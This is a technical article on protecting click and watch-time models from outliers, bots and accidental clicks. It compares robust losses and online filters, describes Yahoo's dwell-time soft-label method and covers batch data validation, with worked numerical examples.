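The immediate loss from choosing at random depends on how much better the learned choices are. *Quick-Draw Bandits* (2025) uses the same shop's data to estimate click rates of 0.49% for random choice and 0.57% and 0.98% for two learned methods. Sending 2% of traffic to random choice instead of the better method would lose about 1% of all clicks. These estimates come from logged data rather than a live comparison.

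Some of the loss from exploration may be recovered later. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes a three-month study on a short-video platform with billions of users, in which exploration gave new and rarely shown videos more exposure and improved users' long-term experience. But Slivkins and colleagues point out that the people who see the weaker choices are often not the ones who benefit. Exploration also adds engineering work.

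An operator can also set aside holdout traffic, which the model's predictions do not control, and use it only for measurement. If A gets 3% there while the model predicts 1.5%, the operator can see an error that does not appear in ordinary calibration reports.

Neither kind of random traffic excludes bots, and false clicks distort small samples more. If an item gets three genuine clicks a day, three false clicks roughly double its measured click rate.

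## Loss functions and updates that limit outliers

An example's influence is how far it can move an estimate, which in gradient descent depends on the derivative of the loss. The derivative of squared error has no limit, so in a model that predicts watch time, one phone left playing overnight can outweigh hundreds of ordinary views. Engineers can limit the influence of such examples by choosing a loss with a bounded derivative, or by shrinking or skipping large updates. Both approaches rely only on the size of the error to identify bad examples, so they suit a watch-time model much better than a click model.

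### Four losses compared

Let r be an example's residual (the outcome minus the prediction) divided by the typical size of a residual. The derivative of the loss at r gives the example's pull on the estimate.

| Loss | Formula | Derivative | Pull when r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | ½r² | r | 10 |
| Absolute | size of r | +1 or −1 | 1 |
| Huber, for r up to c = 1.345 in size | ½r² | r | – |
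| Huber, beyond c | c × (size of r) − ½c² | +c or −c | 1.345 |
| Tukey, for r up to c = 4.685 in size | (c²/6)(1 − (1 − r²/c²)³) | r(1 − r²/c²)² | – |
| Tukey, beyond c | c²/6 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute loss reduces the influence of large errors but has no cut-off, according to *A robust kernel machine regression towards biomarker selection in multi-omics datasets* (2022). Huber loss behaves like squared error for small residuals and like absolute error for large ones. Under Tukey's loss, a residual's influence rises to about 1.34 at a residual of 2.1, then falls, and is zero beyond 4.685. Statisticians call a loss "redescending" if the influence falls like this for large residuals.

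Suppose 5% of examples come from bots, each with a residual of 10. Squared error shifts the estimate by 0.5, Huber loss by about 0.09 and Tukey's loss by almost nothing. If the bots' residuals grow to 1,000, the shift rises to 50 under squared error but stays at about 0.09 under Huber loss.

On clean data with normally distributed errors, Huber loss with the usual threshold is about 95% as efficient as squared error, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026). It therefore needs about 5% more data to reach the same accuracy. A higher threshold brings the estimate closer to the mean, and a lower one brings it closer to the median.

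The gap between the mean and the median can matter more than the lost efficiency. *Enveloped Huber Regression* (2020) notes that Huber regression fits the ordinary linear model when the errors are symmetric. Watch times are usually lopsided. Suppose nine people in ten watch a video for one minute and the tenth watches for 20. The average is 2.9 minutes, but Huber loss with a threshold of two minutes gives an estimate of 1.2, because it limits the influence of the people who liked the video most, even though none of them is a bot.

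Huber loss also doesn't limit the effect of extreme inputs. In a linear model, the gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, multiplied by the input, so a faulty input that is 60 times too large still produces an oversized update. *Exact Coordinate Descent for High-Dimensional Regularized Huber Regression* (2025) therefore multiplies each example's inputs and outcome by min(1, b/‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the size of the input vector and b is a chosen limit.

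### Setting the threshold

The threshold of 1.345 assumes that the engineer knows the typical size of a residual. The usual estimate is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median size of the residuals. For normally distributed errors, the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, so the rule in *Enveloped Huber Regression* is

threshold = 1.345 × MAD / 0.6745

Suppose five watch-time predictions are wrong by 20, 30, 40, 60 and 28,740 seconds, the last because a phone was left on overnight. The MAD is 40 seconds and the threshold is about 80, so the largest error affects the update only as much as an error of 80 seconds would. If the scale were the root mean square of the errors instead, the outlier would raise the threshold to about 17,300 seconds and keep most of its influence.

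Outliers can still distort the median absolute deviation (MAD). If 10% of the residuals are huge, the estimated scale is 13% too high. At 20% it is 32% too high, and at 40% it is about twice the correct value. Once bots produce more than half of the residuals, they determine the median.

Bots can also make the estimated scale too small. If 40% of events come from bots whose watch times match the predictions exactly, the estimate falls to 31% of its correct value, and Tukey's cut-off falls from 4.7 standard deviations to about 1.5. About 14% of genuine examples then have no influence.

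*Exact Coordinate Descent for High-Dimensional Regularized Huber Regression* reports no practical rule for finding the best threshold when the scale is unknown. The conventional threshold of 1.345 works well for normally distributed errors, but an engineer with different data has to test alternatives.

### Skipping extreme gradients

Robust losses date from the 1960s and 1970s, when statisticians usually had all their data before they fitted a model. Streaming data is harder to handle because the learner must decide how to treat a possible outlier before seeing later data that might show whether it is one. Van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, studied how well a learner can do in this setting if at most k of T rounds are outliers. In each round, the learner chooses weights, sees a loss and may update.

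They measure the result by robust regret, which counts only the genuine rounds:

R = sum over genuine rounds of [loss of the learner's weights − loss of fixed weights u]

The comparison weights u can be the best fixed choice in hindsight. The learner doesn't know which rounds count. Its filter works as follows:

1. Keep a list of the k + 1 largest gradient sizes so far, including the current one.
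2. If the current gradient is more than twice the smallest entry on the list, skip the update.
3. Otherwise, pass the example to an ordinary learning algorithm.

A full list has k + 1 entries and at most k are outliers, so at least one is genuine. The smallest entry therefore can't exceed G, the largest genuine gradient, and no gradient above 2G passes the filter. The filter also skips some genuine examples, but because of the factor of two, every k + 1 skipped rounds at least double the smallest entry on the list. The harm from wrongly skipped examples therefore doesn't keep growing with T.

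For gradient descent with a suitable learning rate, the robust regret is at most

2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2)

where D is the greatest distance between any two allowed settings of the weights. The size of the outliers doesn't appear in the bound, but their number does. Over a million rounds, 1,000 outliers make the bound about three times what it would be with none, and 10,000 outliers make it about 21 times as large.

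No algorithm can avoid extra loss that grows in proportion to k. Suppose a single weight must lie between −1 and 1, and each of the first k gradients is +G or −G at random. If the negative gradients are the outliers, the best weight is −1, and if the positive ones are, it is 1. The algorithm cannot distinguish these cases because the gradients all have the same size. On average, its loss exceeds that of the best weight by G in each genuine round among the first k, or by about Gk/2 in total.

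A fixed share of outliers in the data therefore leaves an error proportional to that share, however long the stream runs, as in the earlier advert log with 1% bad traffic.

van Erven and colleagues get a better result by defining outliers as gradients above a fixed percentile. The filter estimates the cut-off from past gradients and passes on only those that almost certainly fall below it. The extra cost is then of order √(T log T), even though the number of outliers grows in proportion to T. But this result requires gradients drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, and it doesn't count any loss on genuine examples above the cut-off.

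The first filter needs a fixed range for the weights, which most models don't have. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, removed this requirement. They show the danger of an unlimited range with a learner that has one weight, whose correct value is 1. When they reversed the sign of its gradient in 20 of 400 rounds, the weight moved exponentially far from the target. The false gradients were of normal size, so clipping would not have reduced them. Their method clips large gradients and adds a penalty on large weights. Its regret is of order ‖u‖G(√T + k), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ‖u‖ is the size of the comparison weights.

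The clipping threshold is harder to choose if G is unknown. Setting it to the largest gradient norm seen so far fails because one huge false gradient raises it permanently. Zhang and Cutkosky start with a low threshold and double it only after more than k gradients have reached it. This adds a term of order (‖u‖² + G²)k to the regret bound.

When G is known, their method also guarantees that the learner never does much worse than a default setting of the weights, however large k is. An operator could use the last trusted version of the model as the default. The algorithm still needs an upper limit on the corruption as an input, which an operator may not have before an attack.

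Feng, Xu and Mannor (2017), in *Outlier Robust Online Learning*, note that a batch with more than 50% outliers can corrupt any robust procedure applied to that batch alone. They fit a separate estimate to each batch and combine the estimates through a running geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Each new estimate moves the running one by a set distance, however far apart the two are. A batch with a click rate of 4.4% would therefore move the click-rate tracker no further than one at 2.1%. The set distance shrinks over time, so the method suits a fixed target better than a moving one.

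### Dropping or fading out large errors

The method that Fukushima and colleagues call SRA discards any update larger than a threshold γ. Their analysis links γ to the learning rate. For a constant rate, their bound on the error is smallest when the rate is proportional to

exp(−γ²/M²) / ((1 − α)γ)

where α is the share of genuine data and M describes how widely the updates vary. A higher threshold lets in larger outliers, so it calls for a lower learning rate. Several constants in the full formula are unknown in practice, and an engineer has to tune them.

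A test of SRA used 20,000 points from an equal mixture of two narrow, well-separated normal distributions, with about 1% of the points replaced by noise spread evenly between −20 and 20. Halfway through, the two means moved from 0.5 and −0.5 to 1 and −1. A threshold of 3 worked best. A threshold of 1 did about as well before the change but worse after it, because it discarded too much new data. Thresholds of 5 or more let in enough noise to harm the estimates even before the change.

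SRA's mean squared error was about 0.01 both before and after the sudden change. The three rival learning methods had errors of about 0.5 before it and 2.0 after it. Estimating both means as zero would give almost exactly the same errors, so the rivals had apparently failed to separate the two distributions even before the change. In a more informative test, where the change was gradual, the best rival's error after the change was 0.315, compared with 0.002 for SRA.

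Instead of a sharp cut-off, Barik, Krishna and Tan (2024), in *LEARN*, reduce the influence of large errors smoothly. Their method replaces an ordinary loss f with

g = −a log(exp(−f/a) + b)

where a and b are positive constants. The gradient of g is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

exp(−f/a) / (exp(−f/a) + b)

This factor approaches zero as the loss grows. With a = b = 1 and f equal to half the squared error, a residual of 1 has a pull of 0.38, a residual of 3 has a pull of 0.03, and a residual of 10 has almost none.

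LEARN doesn't require the number of outliers as an input, and its guarantee allows the best weights to change. If the weights are bounded, the regret on clean rounds is of order √(VT) + k, where V is the total distance that the best weights move from round to round. The guarantee requires the loss to have a minimum curvature above zero and to stay within a limit B in clean rounds.

This bound is of limited use for a stream of user events. V measures how much the best weights for each single round differ from the best for the next. If each round is one noisy event, these weights vary widely even when behaviour is stable, so V grows with T and the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of events. The bound also contains a factor of 1 + b exp(B/a), which is about 22,000 when a = b = 1 and B = 10.

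Barik and colleagues tested LEARN on a regression task with 100,000 rounds and a classification task with 10,000. They compared it with ordinary gradient descent and with van Erven and colleagues' filter, which they ran once with the true number of outliers, k, and once with an estimate 25% too low. Without outliers, LEARN did clearly worse than the others because its small early updates slowed its learning. As k rose to T^(2/3), or about 2,150 outliers in the regression task, LEARN's regret stayed roughly the same while the others' grew significantly. When a quarter of the rounds were outliers, every method's regret kept rising.

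These tests provide no evidence about adaptation because the correct weights never changed. Outliers were also easy to distinguish once the model had learned the pattern, because the clean regression data contained almost no noise, while real watch times vary far more.

### Robust Bayesian filters

A Bayesian filter keeps an estimate of the weights and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The best-known version, the Kalman filter, multiplies each residual by a gain and adds the result to the estimate. The gain is high when the estimate is uncertain and low when the observations are noisy. But the gain doesn't depend on the size of the residual, so one outlier can move the estimate any distance.

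Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, introduced a version called WoLF, which treats a surprising observation as if it were noisier. One form of WoLF multiplies the weight of the observation by

1 / (1 + r²/c²)

where r is now the unscaled residual and c is a chosen constant. Suppose the estimate has a variance of 0.1, the observations have a noise variance of 1, and c is 2. A residual of 10 moves the ordinary filter by 0.91 and WoLF by 0.04. A residual of 1 moves them by 0.09 and 0.07. Another form ignores any observation beyond a fixed threshold.

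WoLF matched or outperformed other robust filters with less computation on tasks that included tracking objects and training small neural networks online. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) also proves that WoLF is robust to outliers and that the standard Kalman filter is not. However, the computation per update grows with the cube of the number of weights. A model with a million weights would need on the order of 10¹⁸ operations per update, so a large recommender would have to use an approximation or apply the filter to only a few weights.

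*Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) studies a filter that switches between regimes and adds new ones when the data require them. A single outlier can also cause such a filter to add a spurious regime, so protecting the estimates within each regime isn't enough.

### Why trimming fails on clicks

When a model predicts a 2% click rate, the factor (p − y) in the log-loss gradient has magnitude 0.98 for a click and 0.02 for a non-click. A rule that drops examples where this magnitude exceeds 0.5 therefore removes every click as an outlier. The model then trains only on non-clicks, and its prediction falls towards zero.

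Capping the gradient is less drastic but still biases the prediction. If an engineer caps (p − y) at 0.5, the updates balance when 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.98p, so the prediction settles at about 1% instead of the true rate of 2%.

The usual threshold does much more harm. At least 98% of the residuals come from non-clicks, so the MAD is 0.02 and the Huber threshold is 0.04. With that cap, the prediction settles at about 0.08%. If the engineer recalculates the threshold as the prediction falls, the threshold falls too, and the prediction eventually falls to zero. Tukey's cut-off would be 0.14, so clicks would have no influence from the start.

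A fixed cut-off can also treat similar adverts very differently. Suppose people click each of two adverts 12% of the time, the model predicts 9% for one and 11% for the other, and the trainer drops gradients above 0.9. The trainer ignores every click on the first advert, so its prediction falls towards zero, while the second keeps its clicks and its prediction rises towards 12%.

The filter that keeps the k + 1 largest gradients fails in two stages. Suppose k is 1,000 and all inputs have the same size. Until the list holds 1,001 clicks, its smallest entry is a non-click, so the filter skips every click. At a 2% click rate, that lasts for about 50,000 showings. After that, the smallest entry is about 0.98 and the cut-off is twice that, about 1.96. No log-loss gradient is that large, so the filter lets through every click, including those from bots.

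The percentile version would also discard the clicks if its cut-off were the 95th percentile. Its guarantee would still hold, because it would cover only the loss on non-clicks. For logistic loss, van Erven and colleagues describe a safer alternative that filters on the size of the input vector instead of the gradient, so it treats a click and a non-click with the same inputs alike. It can remove examples with corrupted inputs, but not false clicks with ordinary inputs.

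Log loss already limits the size of each example's gradient with respect to the logit to at most 1, so a robust loss is less necessary for a click model than for a watch-time model.

Even in a watch-time model, robust losses don't help against bots that produce plausible events in bulk. Suppose 30% of views come from bots that watch slightly too long, each with a residual of 1. Squared error shifts the estimate by 0.3. Huber and Tukey losses shift it by about 0.35, because they reduce the influence of some unusual people but barely reduce the influence of the bots. A shared address or identical timing may reveal these bots, but a loss function applied to each view separately doesn't use that evidence.

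### The cost of robustness after a real change

The first examples after a real change are outliers to the old model, so a loss that limits the influence of outliers also slows the model's response to the change. The values in the table are for a learning rate of 0.1, a fixed scale and no noise.

| Loss | Movement caused by one outlier at 10 | Updates to close half of a real change of 3 | Updates to close half of a real change of 10 |
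|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1.0 | 7 | 7 |
| Absolute | 0.1 | 15 | 50 |
| Huber | 0.13 | 11 | 37 |
| Tukey | 0 | 12 | Practically never |

After a moderate change, models trained with Huber and Tukey losses adapt only somewhat more slowly than with squared error. After a large one, Huber loss takes about five times as long as squared error, while Tukey's loss treats every new example as an outlier, so the model doesn't adapt. SRA can fail in the same way, because it discards nearly all the new data if a change makes nearly every update larger than the threshold. In the test with two distributions, SRA could use the new data because each mean moved by only 0.5 and the threshold was 3.

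WoLF can recover after a real change because its uncertainty grows while it discounts observations, and this raises the gain. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the filter adds 0.01 to its variance before each observation, and c is 2. After a real change of 10, WoLF needs about 40 updates to close half the gap, compared with seven for an ordinary Kalman filter. The form that ignores observations beyond a threshold doesn't recover this way, because an observation with zero weight has no effect however uncertain the filter is.

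Engineers can speed up adaptation by re-estimating the residual scale for each batch. *Renewable Online Expectile Regression for Heterogeneous Streaming Data with Abnormal Batches* (2026) describes a streaming method that calculates residuals from the previous estimate and sets the Huber threshold from their MAD. If every outcome in a batch has moved by five standard deviations, the MAD rises to about 5 and the threshold to about 10. Most of the batch then falls within the threshold, and the model can adapt at full speed. The threshold also rises when bots produce most of the batch, so the model can adapt to their data just as quickly.

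The method in *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* holds back an example with a large residual until the next example arrives. If the next residual is normal, the method labels the earlier example an outlier. Otherwise, it sends the earlier example to a drift detector, which looks for persistent errors.

The cut-offs in this method come from the mean and standard deviation of the residuals in a training window, so outliers in the window can raise them. In a window of 100 residuals of typical size 1, a single residual of 100 raises the outlier cut-off from about 2.6 to 27. The waiting rule also works better for isolated faults, such as a single bad sensor reading, than for bot attacks. A bot can produce hundreds of bad events in a row, and the drift detector may classify them as a real change.

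## Removing accidental clicks without biasing the prediction

An accidental click has the same gradient as an intentional one with the same inputs, so a robust loss treats them alike. Dwell time, the time a person spends on the advertiser's page, can help to tell them apart, because someone who taps an advert by mistake usually goes straight back.

*Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising* (Kaplan, Krasne and colleagues, 2021) describes using dwell time to clean the training data of a live system that placed "native" adverts, which resemble the articles around them, on Yahoo's sites and apps. Yahoo closed the platform in 2023, according to Axios (*Taboola expects its 30-year Yahoo deal, now live, to boost annual revenue*), so the figures below describe the system before it closed.

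### Clicks that last under three seconds

The system showed more than two billion adverts a day. Its click model trained once on each new batch, using a variant of Adagrad, and the serving machines received new weights about every 15 minutes. An auction ranked the adverts by expected revenue per showing, which is the advertiser's bid times the predicted click rate.

Kaplan and colleagues counted a click as accidental if its dwell time was under three seconds. In a week of data, 4.17% of all clicks were accidental by this definition. The rate was 4.77% on tablets and 6.37% on smartphones. It was also 6.37% among people who had seen at most ten of the system's adverts in the past month, compared with 1.58% among people who had seen more than a thousand.

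These shares are probably too low, because the system had recorded dwell time for only 13% of clicks, all on phones and tablets, and the analysis treated every other click as a long one. The 4.17% of all clicks is about 32% of the clicks with a recorded dwell time. Those clicks may not be typical, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole system.

The choice of advert seemed to have little effect on the rate of accidental clicks. Of two campaigns shown in the same position on the same site, one had a 45.5% higher click rate overall, but its rate of accidental clicks was only 6.1% higher.

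### Why deleting the clicks fails

A model trained on accidental clicks learns preferences that people don't have. But deleting those clicks makes the model predict too few clicks overall, which is a problem because Yahoo's advertisers paid for accidental clicks too.

Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click and people click 2% of the time, accidents included. The auction should value 1,000 showings at $20. If the trainer deletes 4.17% of the clicks, the estimate falls to about $19.17. If a site accepts only adverts worth at least $19.50 per 1,000 showings, this advert will no longer appear there. Yahoo also had several ranking systems competing for the same space, and some sites compared its adverts with offers from elsewhere, so a system that predicts too few clicks loses those contests as well.

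Deleting accidental clicks can also change which advert wins within one system. Suppose advert A bids $2 and has an intentional click rate of 0.5%, while advert B bids $1 and has a rate of 1.05%. Accidental clicks add 0.1 percentage points to both rates, so 1,000 showings are worth $12 for A and $11.50 for B. Deleting those clicks lowers the model's estimates to $10 for A and $10.50 for B, so B wins even though A is worth more.

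In *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!*, an earlier team at Yahoo (Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues, 2018) deleted accidental clicks from a click model's training data and tested the model on about 1.8% of the advertising traffic in Yahoo's apps. They reported a 3.9% higher click rate and 0.2% more revenue per thousand showings.

Kaplan and colleagues give a different account of that filter. They say it made the model underpredict online and win fewer auctions, so Yahoo did not adopt it. The two accounts could both be true, because the 2018 results are averages per showing. A model that wins fewer auctions may win mainly the most promising ones, which raises the averages while total revenue falls. Neither paper reports the totals needed to check this.

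Yahoo then tried deleting the clicks and adding a correction to the predictions for each segment of traffic. That also performed poorly, probably because the corrections were inaccurate.

### Spreading the clicks as soft labels

The 2021 method keeps the total number of clicks but changes where the accidental ones count. It uses soft labels, which are training labels that can take any value between 0 and 1. For each new period of data, training works as follows:

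1. Split the clicks into accidental and intentional ones at three seconds.
2. Update a small auxiliary model that predicts accidental clicks. Accidental clicks have the label 1 and non-clicks the label 0, and intentional clicks are left out.
3. Label each accidental click and each non-click with the auxiliary model's prediction for it.
4. Label each intentional click 1.
5. Update the main click model on all these examples with cross-entropy, which is log loss extended to soft labels.

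The main model's gradient is (p − ℓ)x, where the soft label ℓ replaces the outcome y. An accidental click might get a label of 0.004 instead of 1, the same label a non-click would get in the same circumstances.

The auxiliary model's inputs are the site and position of the advert, technical details such as the device and browser, and the number of adverts the person has seen in the past month. It receives no information about the advert itself, so its predictions spread accidental clicks over all adverts that appeared in similar circumstances.

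The main model stays calibrated because training with cross-entropy makes the average prediction equal the average label, if training reaches its optimum. Let I be the number of intentional clicks and A the number of accidental ones. The auxiliary model's predictions for the accidental clicks and non-clicks add up to A. The main model uses these predictions as labels, and its labels for the intentional clicks add up to I. The main model's predictions therefore add up to I + A, the total number of clicks.

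Suppose a service shows two adverts 500 times each, in the same position and to similar people. There are 16 intentional clicks and 4 accidental ones, and by chance all four accidental clicks are on advert B. The auxiliary model predicts an accidental-click probability of 4/984, or about 0.41%, for each of the 984 showings without an intentional click.

| | Advert A | Advert B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
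| Intentional clicks | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Accidental clicks | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Non-clicks | 488 | 492 | 980 |
| Click rate with every click kept | 2.4% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Click rate with accidental clicks deleted | 2.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Average soft label | 2.8% | 1.2% | 2.0% |

Advertising engineers often measure calibration as the sum of predictions divided by the sum of outcomes, as in *CriteoPrivateAds* (2025). A model that matched the soft labels would score 20/20 = 1 here, and one trained after deletion would score about 0.8. The soft labels also remove the luck that favoured B. If accidents are equally likely on both adverts, each advert should get about two of the four accidental clicks.

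Leaving intentional clicks out of the auxiliary model makes the totals match. If intentional clicks counted as non-accidents, the auxiliary model would predict 4/1,000 for each showing, and the labels on the 984 showings would add up to 3.94 instead of 4.

Yahoo's system also trained on only a sample of the non-clicks, to save computing power, and corrected the predictions afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the main model must still train on every accidental click, even though it treats them like non-clicks. Suppose the trainer keeps one non-click in ten, or 98 in this example. If it keeps all four accidental clicks, the soft labels still add up to 4, and the corrected prediction is 2%. If it also dropped nine in ten accidental clicks, the prediction would be about 3% too high.

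In practice, neither model reaches its optimum, and the auxiliary model's error carries over to the main one. If it predicts 4.4 accidental clicks instead of 4, the main model's total is 2% too high. A sudden change can cause larger errors. Tolomei and colleagues saw the share of accidental clicks change when one app got a new interface. If a redesign doubled the accidental clicks in the example to 8 while the auxiliary model still predicted 4, the labels would add up to 20 instead of 24. The main model would then predict 17% too few clicks until the auxiliary model learned the new rate.

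The calibration argument also applies only to the overall average. Kaplan and colleagues note that people sometimes click because they mistake an advert for ordinary content, which presumably happens more with some adverts than others. If a misleading headline caused B's four accidental clicks, the soft labels would wrongly assign two of them to A. The evidence that accidental clicks don't depend on the advert comes from a comparison of only two campaigns.

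### Results offline and on live traffic

The offline test compared the new model with the production model on Yahoo's desktop home page over 15 days. The new model's log loss was 0.39% lower on average. The desktop page did not record dwell time, so both models could be scored on the same clicks. The gain suggests that cleaner phone and tablet data improved what the model learned about users and adverts in general. But the test did not measure accuracy on phones and tablets, where the relabelled clicks came from.

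In the online test, each model served 1% of traffic for 11 days. The new model earned 1.18% more revenue per thousand showings. Kaplan and colleagues say the two groups were practically equal in size, so this was also a gain in total revenue.

The paper describes the result as statistically significant because it covers many millions of showings, but it gives no confidence interval. Showings from one large campaign aren't independent, so their number overstates the evidence. Yahoo also kept the data and the absolute figures confidential, and the paper acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the experiments.

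The test was not designed to show whether people made fewer accidental clicks. It compared the new model only with one that kept every click. A third group with the accidental clicks deleted would have shown how much of the gain came from preserving calibration.

### Where to set the threshold

Kaplan and colleagues chose three seconds because it gave the best offline results of the values they tried. Picking the best of several results makes the 0.39% figure slightly optimistic, but the online test was separate.

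A wrong threshold doesn't invalidate the calibration argument, because every click still counts once, as either intentional or accidental. But it does affect what the model learns. If the threshold is too high, the method spreads real preferences evenly over all adverts, and if it is too low, false preferences remain. The 87% of clicks without a dwell time all count as intentional, which also keeps the calibration argument valid but leaves in false preferences from any accidental clicks among them.

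Other companies used lower values. For adverts it placed in other companies' apps and sites, Facebook stopped counting clicks that led to less than two seconds on the destination page, according to its *Updates to Clicks and Impression Reporting* (2017). Tolomei and colleagues estimated thresholds from the data instead. For each advert, they fitted the logarithms of its dwell times with up to three overlapping bell curves, meant to represent accidental, short and long visits. They took the median of each advert's accidental curve, then the median of those values across all adverts. The typical threshold was 2.1 seconds per app, with 2.44 on Android and 1.80 on iOS. But because the threshold is based on medians, a filter that uses it misses about half of the accidental clicks.

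No one can check these estimates against what people intended, because nobody recorded it. A slow connection or a disappointing page can also produce a short visit. Recorded durations can be misleading too, because many website analytics tools record a visit of zero seconds when someone reads one page without clicking again, according to Google's *About invalid traffic*.

Recommenders for articles and posts have moved away from a single fixed threshold. LinkedIn's engineers found that a fixed threshold for a "long" visit couldn't adjust to changing habits and favoured content that takes longer to read. *LiRank* (2024) describes their alternative, a percentile that they recalculate daily and that depends on the position, type of content and platform.

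Xie, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation*, set a basic threshold of 15 seconds for counting a click on a WeChat article. They also kept shorter clicks from people who rarely click, and clicks that lasted longer than the shortest tenth of visits to the same article, but rejected every click under five seconds. They used the rejected clicks, about 14% of the total, as negative examples. In a seven-day test on nearly five million users, this raised the click rate by 1.9%, or by 2.6% when longer visits also got more weight.

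WeChat's model therefore predicts worthwhile reads instead of clicks, so its predictions underestimate click rates. This matters less for ranking articles than for an ad auction, where each advertiser's bid is multiplied by the predicted click rate.

### Predicting each kind of click separately

Kaplan and colleagues considered a more direct solution, in which one model predicts intentional clicks, another predicts accidental clicks, and the serving system adds the two predictions. They expected similar accuracy, but running two models for every advert would have greatly reduced the number of requests the system could handle.

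*MARCO* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system at Meta that avoids most of that overhead by adding outputs to a shared network. The system predicts purchases and other conversions after a click. Taps on an advert's action button lead to conversions nearly four times as often as likes and comments, which Meta also logs as clicks. A single prediction was too low for the taps and too high for the likes and comments, but the errors cancelled in the overall average. Separate outputs for the two groups removed more than 99% of the error in each, without increasing serving time. In a live test, conversions per click rose by 2.80%.

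This result is about conversions, and the two kinds of click differ by button rather than dwell time, but it still weakens the cost argument against separate predictions. Separate outputs would also let an operator change how much accidental clicks count in the auction without retraining the model.

### Soft labels without dwell time

Dwell time can take substantial resources to collect, and *Efficient Content-based Recommendation Model Training via Noise-aware Coreset Selection* (2026) describes researchers using a high loss as a sign of a noisy example instead. New items also have high losses, even when their data are good, because the model has trained on little data about them. In *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore correct the labels of new videos on the Chinese platform Kuaishou by comparing them with older ones.

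For each new video, their system finds established videos with similar content and predicts the user's interest in them. The corrected label is a weighted average of this prediction and the logged outcome. The prediction's weight is higher when the outcome is surprising and the video has few interactions, but it never exceeds one half. In a five-day test on a model that trains continuously, watch time for new videos rose by 2.9% and the number of short views fell by 2.0%.

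This method has no guarantee like the one for Yahoo's soft labels. Suppose people click a new video 2% of the time, and both the model and the comparison with older videos correctly predict 2%. The method lowers a click's label from 1 to about 0.51 because clicks are surprising, but leaves a non-click's label near 0. The labels then average about 1.1%, so a model trained on them would predict roughly half the true rate. Kuaishou uses the method in the model that selects candidates for later ranking, where their order matters more than the exact probability.

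### Bots and clicks that nobody pays for

Yahoo's method preserves the total number of clicks because advertisers paid for all of them. Google currently doesn't charge advertisers for accidental clicks or bot clicks that it detects. An auction with this policy should count a detected accidental click as a non-click, since the person saw the advert and the click earned nothing. Soft labels would make its predicted revenue too high.

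Tolomei and colleagues proposed charging a reduced price for accidental clicks, 75% of the full price in one of their examples. At that price, multiplying the soft labels by 0.75 would make the 20 clicks in the earlier example count as 19, which matches what the advertisers would pay.

Bots produce false showings as well as false clicks. In the earlier log, where bots make up 1% of traffic and click everything, soft labels would preserve the inflated click rate of 2.98%. Removing only the bots' clicks gives 1.98%, and removing their showings as well gives the human rate of 2%.

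Bots also break the assumption that false clicks don't depend on the advert. If a script attacks one advert, an auxiliary model without information about adverts would spread the false clicks over every other advert in the same position. Adding the advert as an input would attribute them to the attacked advert, but the main model would then learn the inflated rate. In any case, a three-second threshold can't identify a bot that stays on the page for four seconds.

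## Testing a batch before using it

Batch screening tests each new batch against past data or the current model before the trainer uses it. This can catch faults that can't be seen in any single event. For example, one click on an advert isn't enough to reveal a fault, but if 4.4% of a batch's showings end in a click when the model expects 2%, something has changed.

### Checking formats and inputs

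The simplest checks compare a batch with a schema, a description of the values each input may take. The TensorFlow library's data validation tool computes summary statistics for the data and looks for conflicts with the schema. For example, it reports an anomaly if the schema defines a whole-number input as yes or no, but the input's largest value is above 1. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* describes a Google system that hundreds of product teams use to check several petabytes of data a day. Such checks matter because a training pipeline often keeps running when its data are wrong.

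A range check would catch an input that switches from minutes to seconds, but not a clock stuck at noon, because 12 is a valid hour. Text is harder to check. *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) reports that existing methods raise many false alarms on text columns in production data. It instead infers a pattern for each column from a large collection of other data.

To catch the stuck clock, the operator has to compare the batch's distribution of hours with the usual one. TensorFlow measures the distance between two distributions as the largest change in any one category's share. If noon normally has 5% of the traffic and every record now gives the hour as 12, the distance is 0.95. But if phones really rise from 50% to 80% of traffic one evening, the distance is 0.3, and the check raises an alarm about good data.

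TensorFlow compares each span of data with the previous one, such as one day with the day before. After a sudden, lasting change, this method raises one alarm and then uses the new data as its reference, but it can miss slow changes. If AI agents grow from 4% to 20% of traffic at half a percentage point a day, the distance between consecutive days never exceeds 0.005, even though the distance between the first and last days is 0.16.

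Running many separate checks also produces many false alarms. If 200 independent checks each have a 1% false alarm rate, 87% of clean batches will trigger at least one alarm. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method with higher precision, the share of alarms that are correct. In a case study at a large technology company, its precision was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. If only one in five of the earlier method's alarms were correct, more than half of the new method's alarms would still be false.

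Input checks can't catch a bot that copies ordinary inputs and clicks everything. For that, the operator needs a test that uses outcomes.

### Trying the update first

One way to test a batch is to update a copy of the model with it and compare the copy's loss with the current model's on trusted data. If the copy's loss is higher by more than a set margin, the trainer discards the update.

The trusted data must not come from the batch under test. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) warns that data held out for validation probably have the same corruption as the training data, so a badly retrained model can still pass.

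The trusted set also has to be large. In the click-rate tracker, the jump from 2% to 2.24% after the bad batch raises the average log loss on clean data by only about 0.00014. The trusted set needs about 57,000 showings for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

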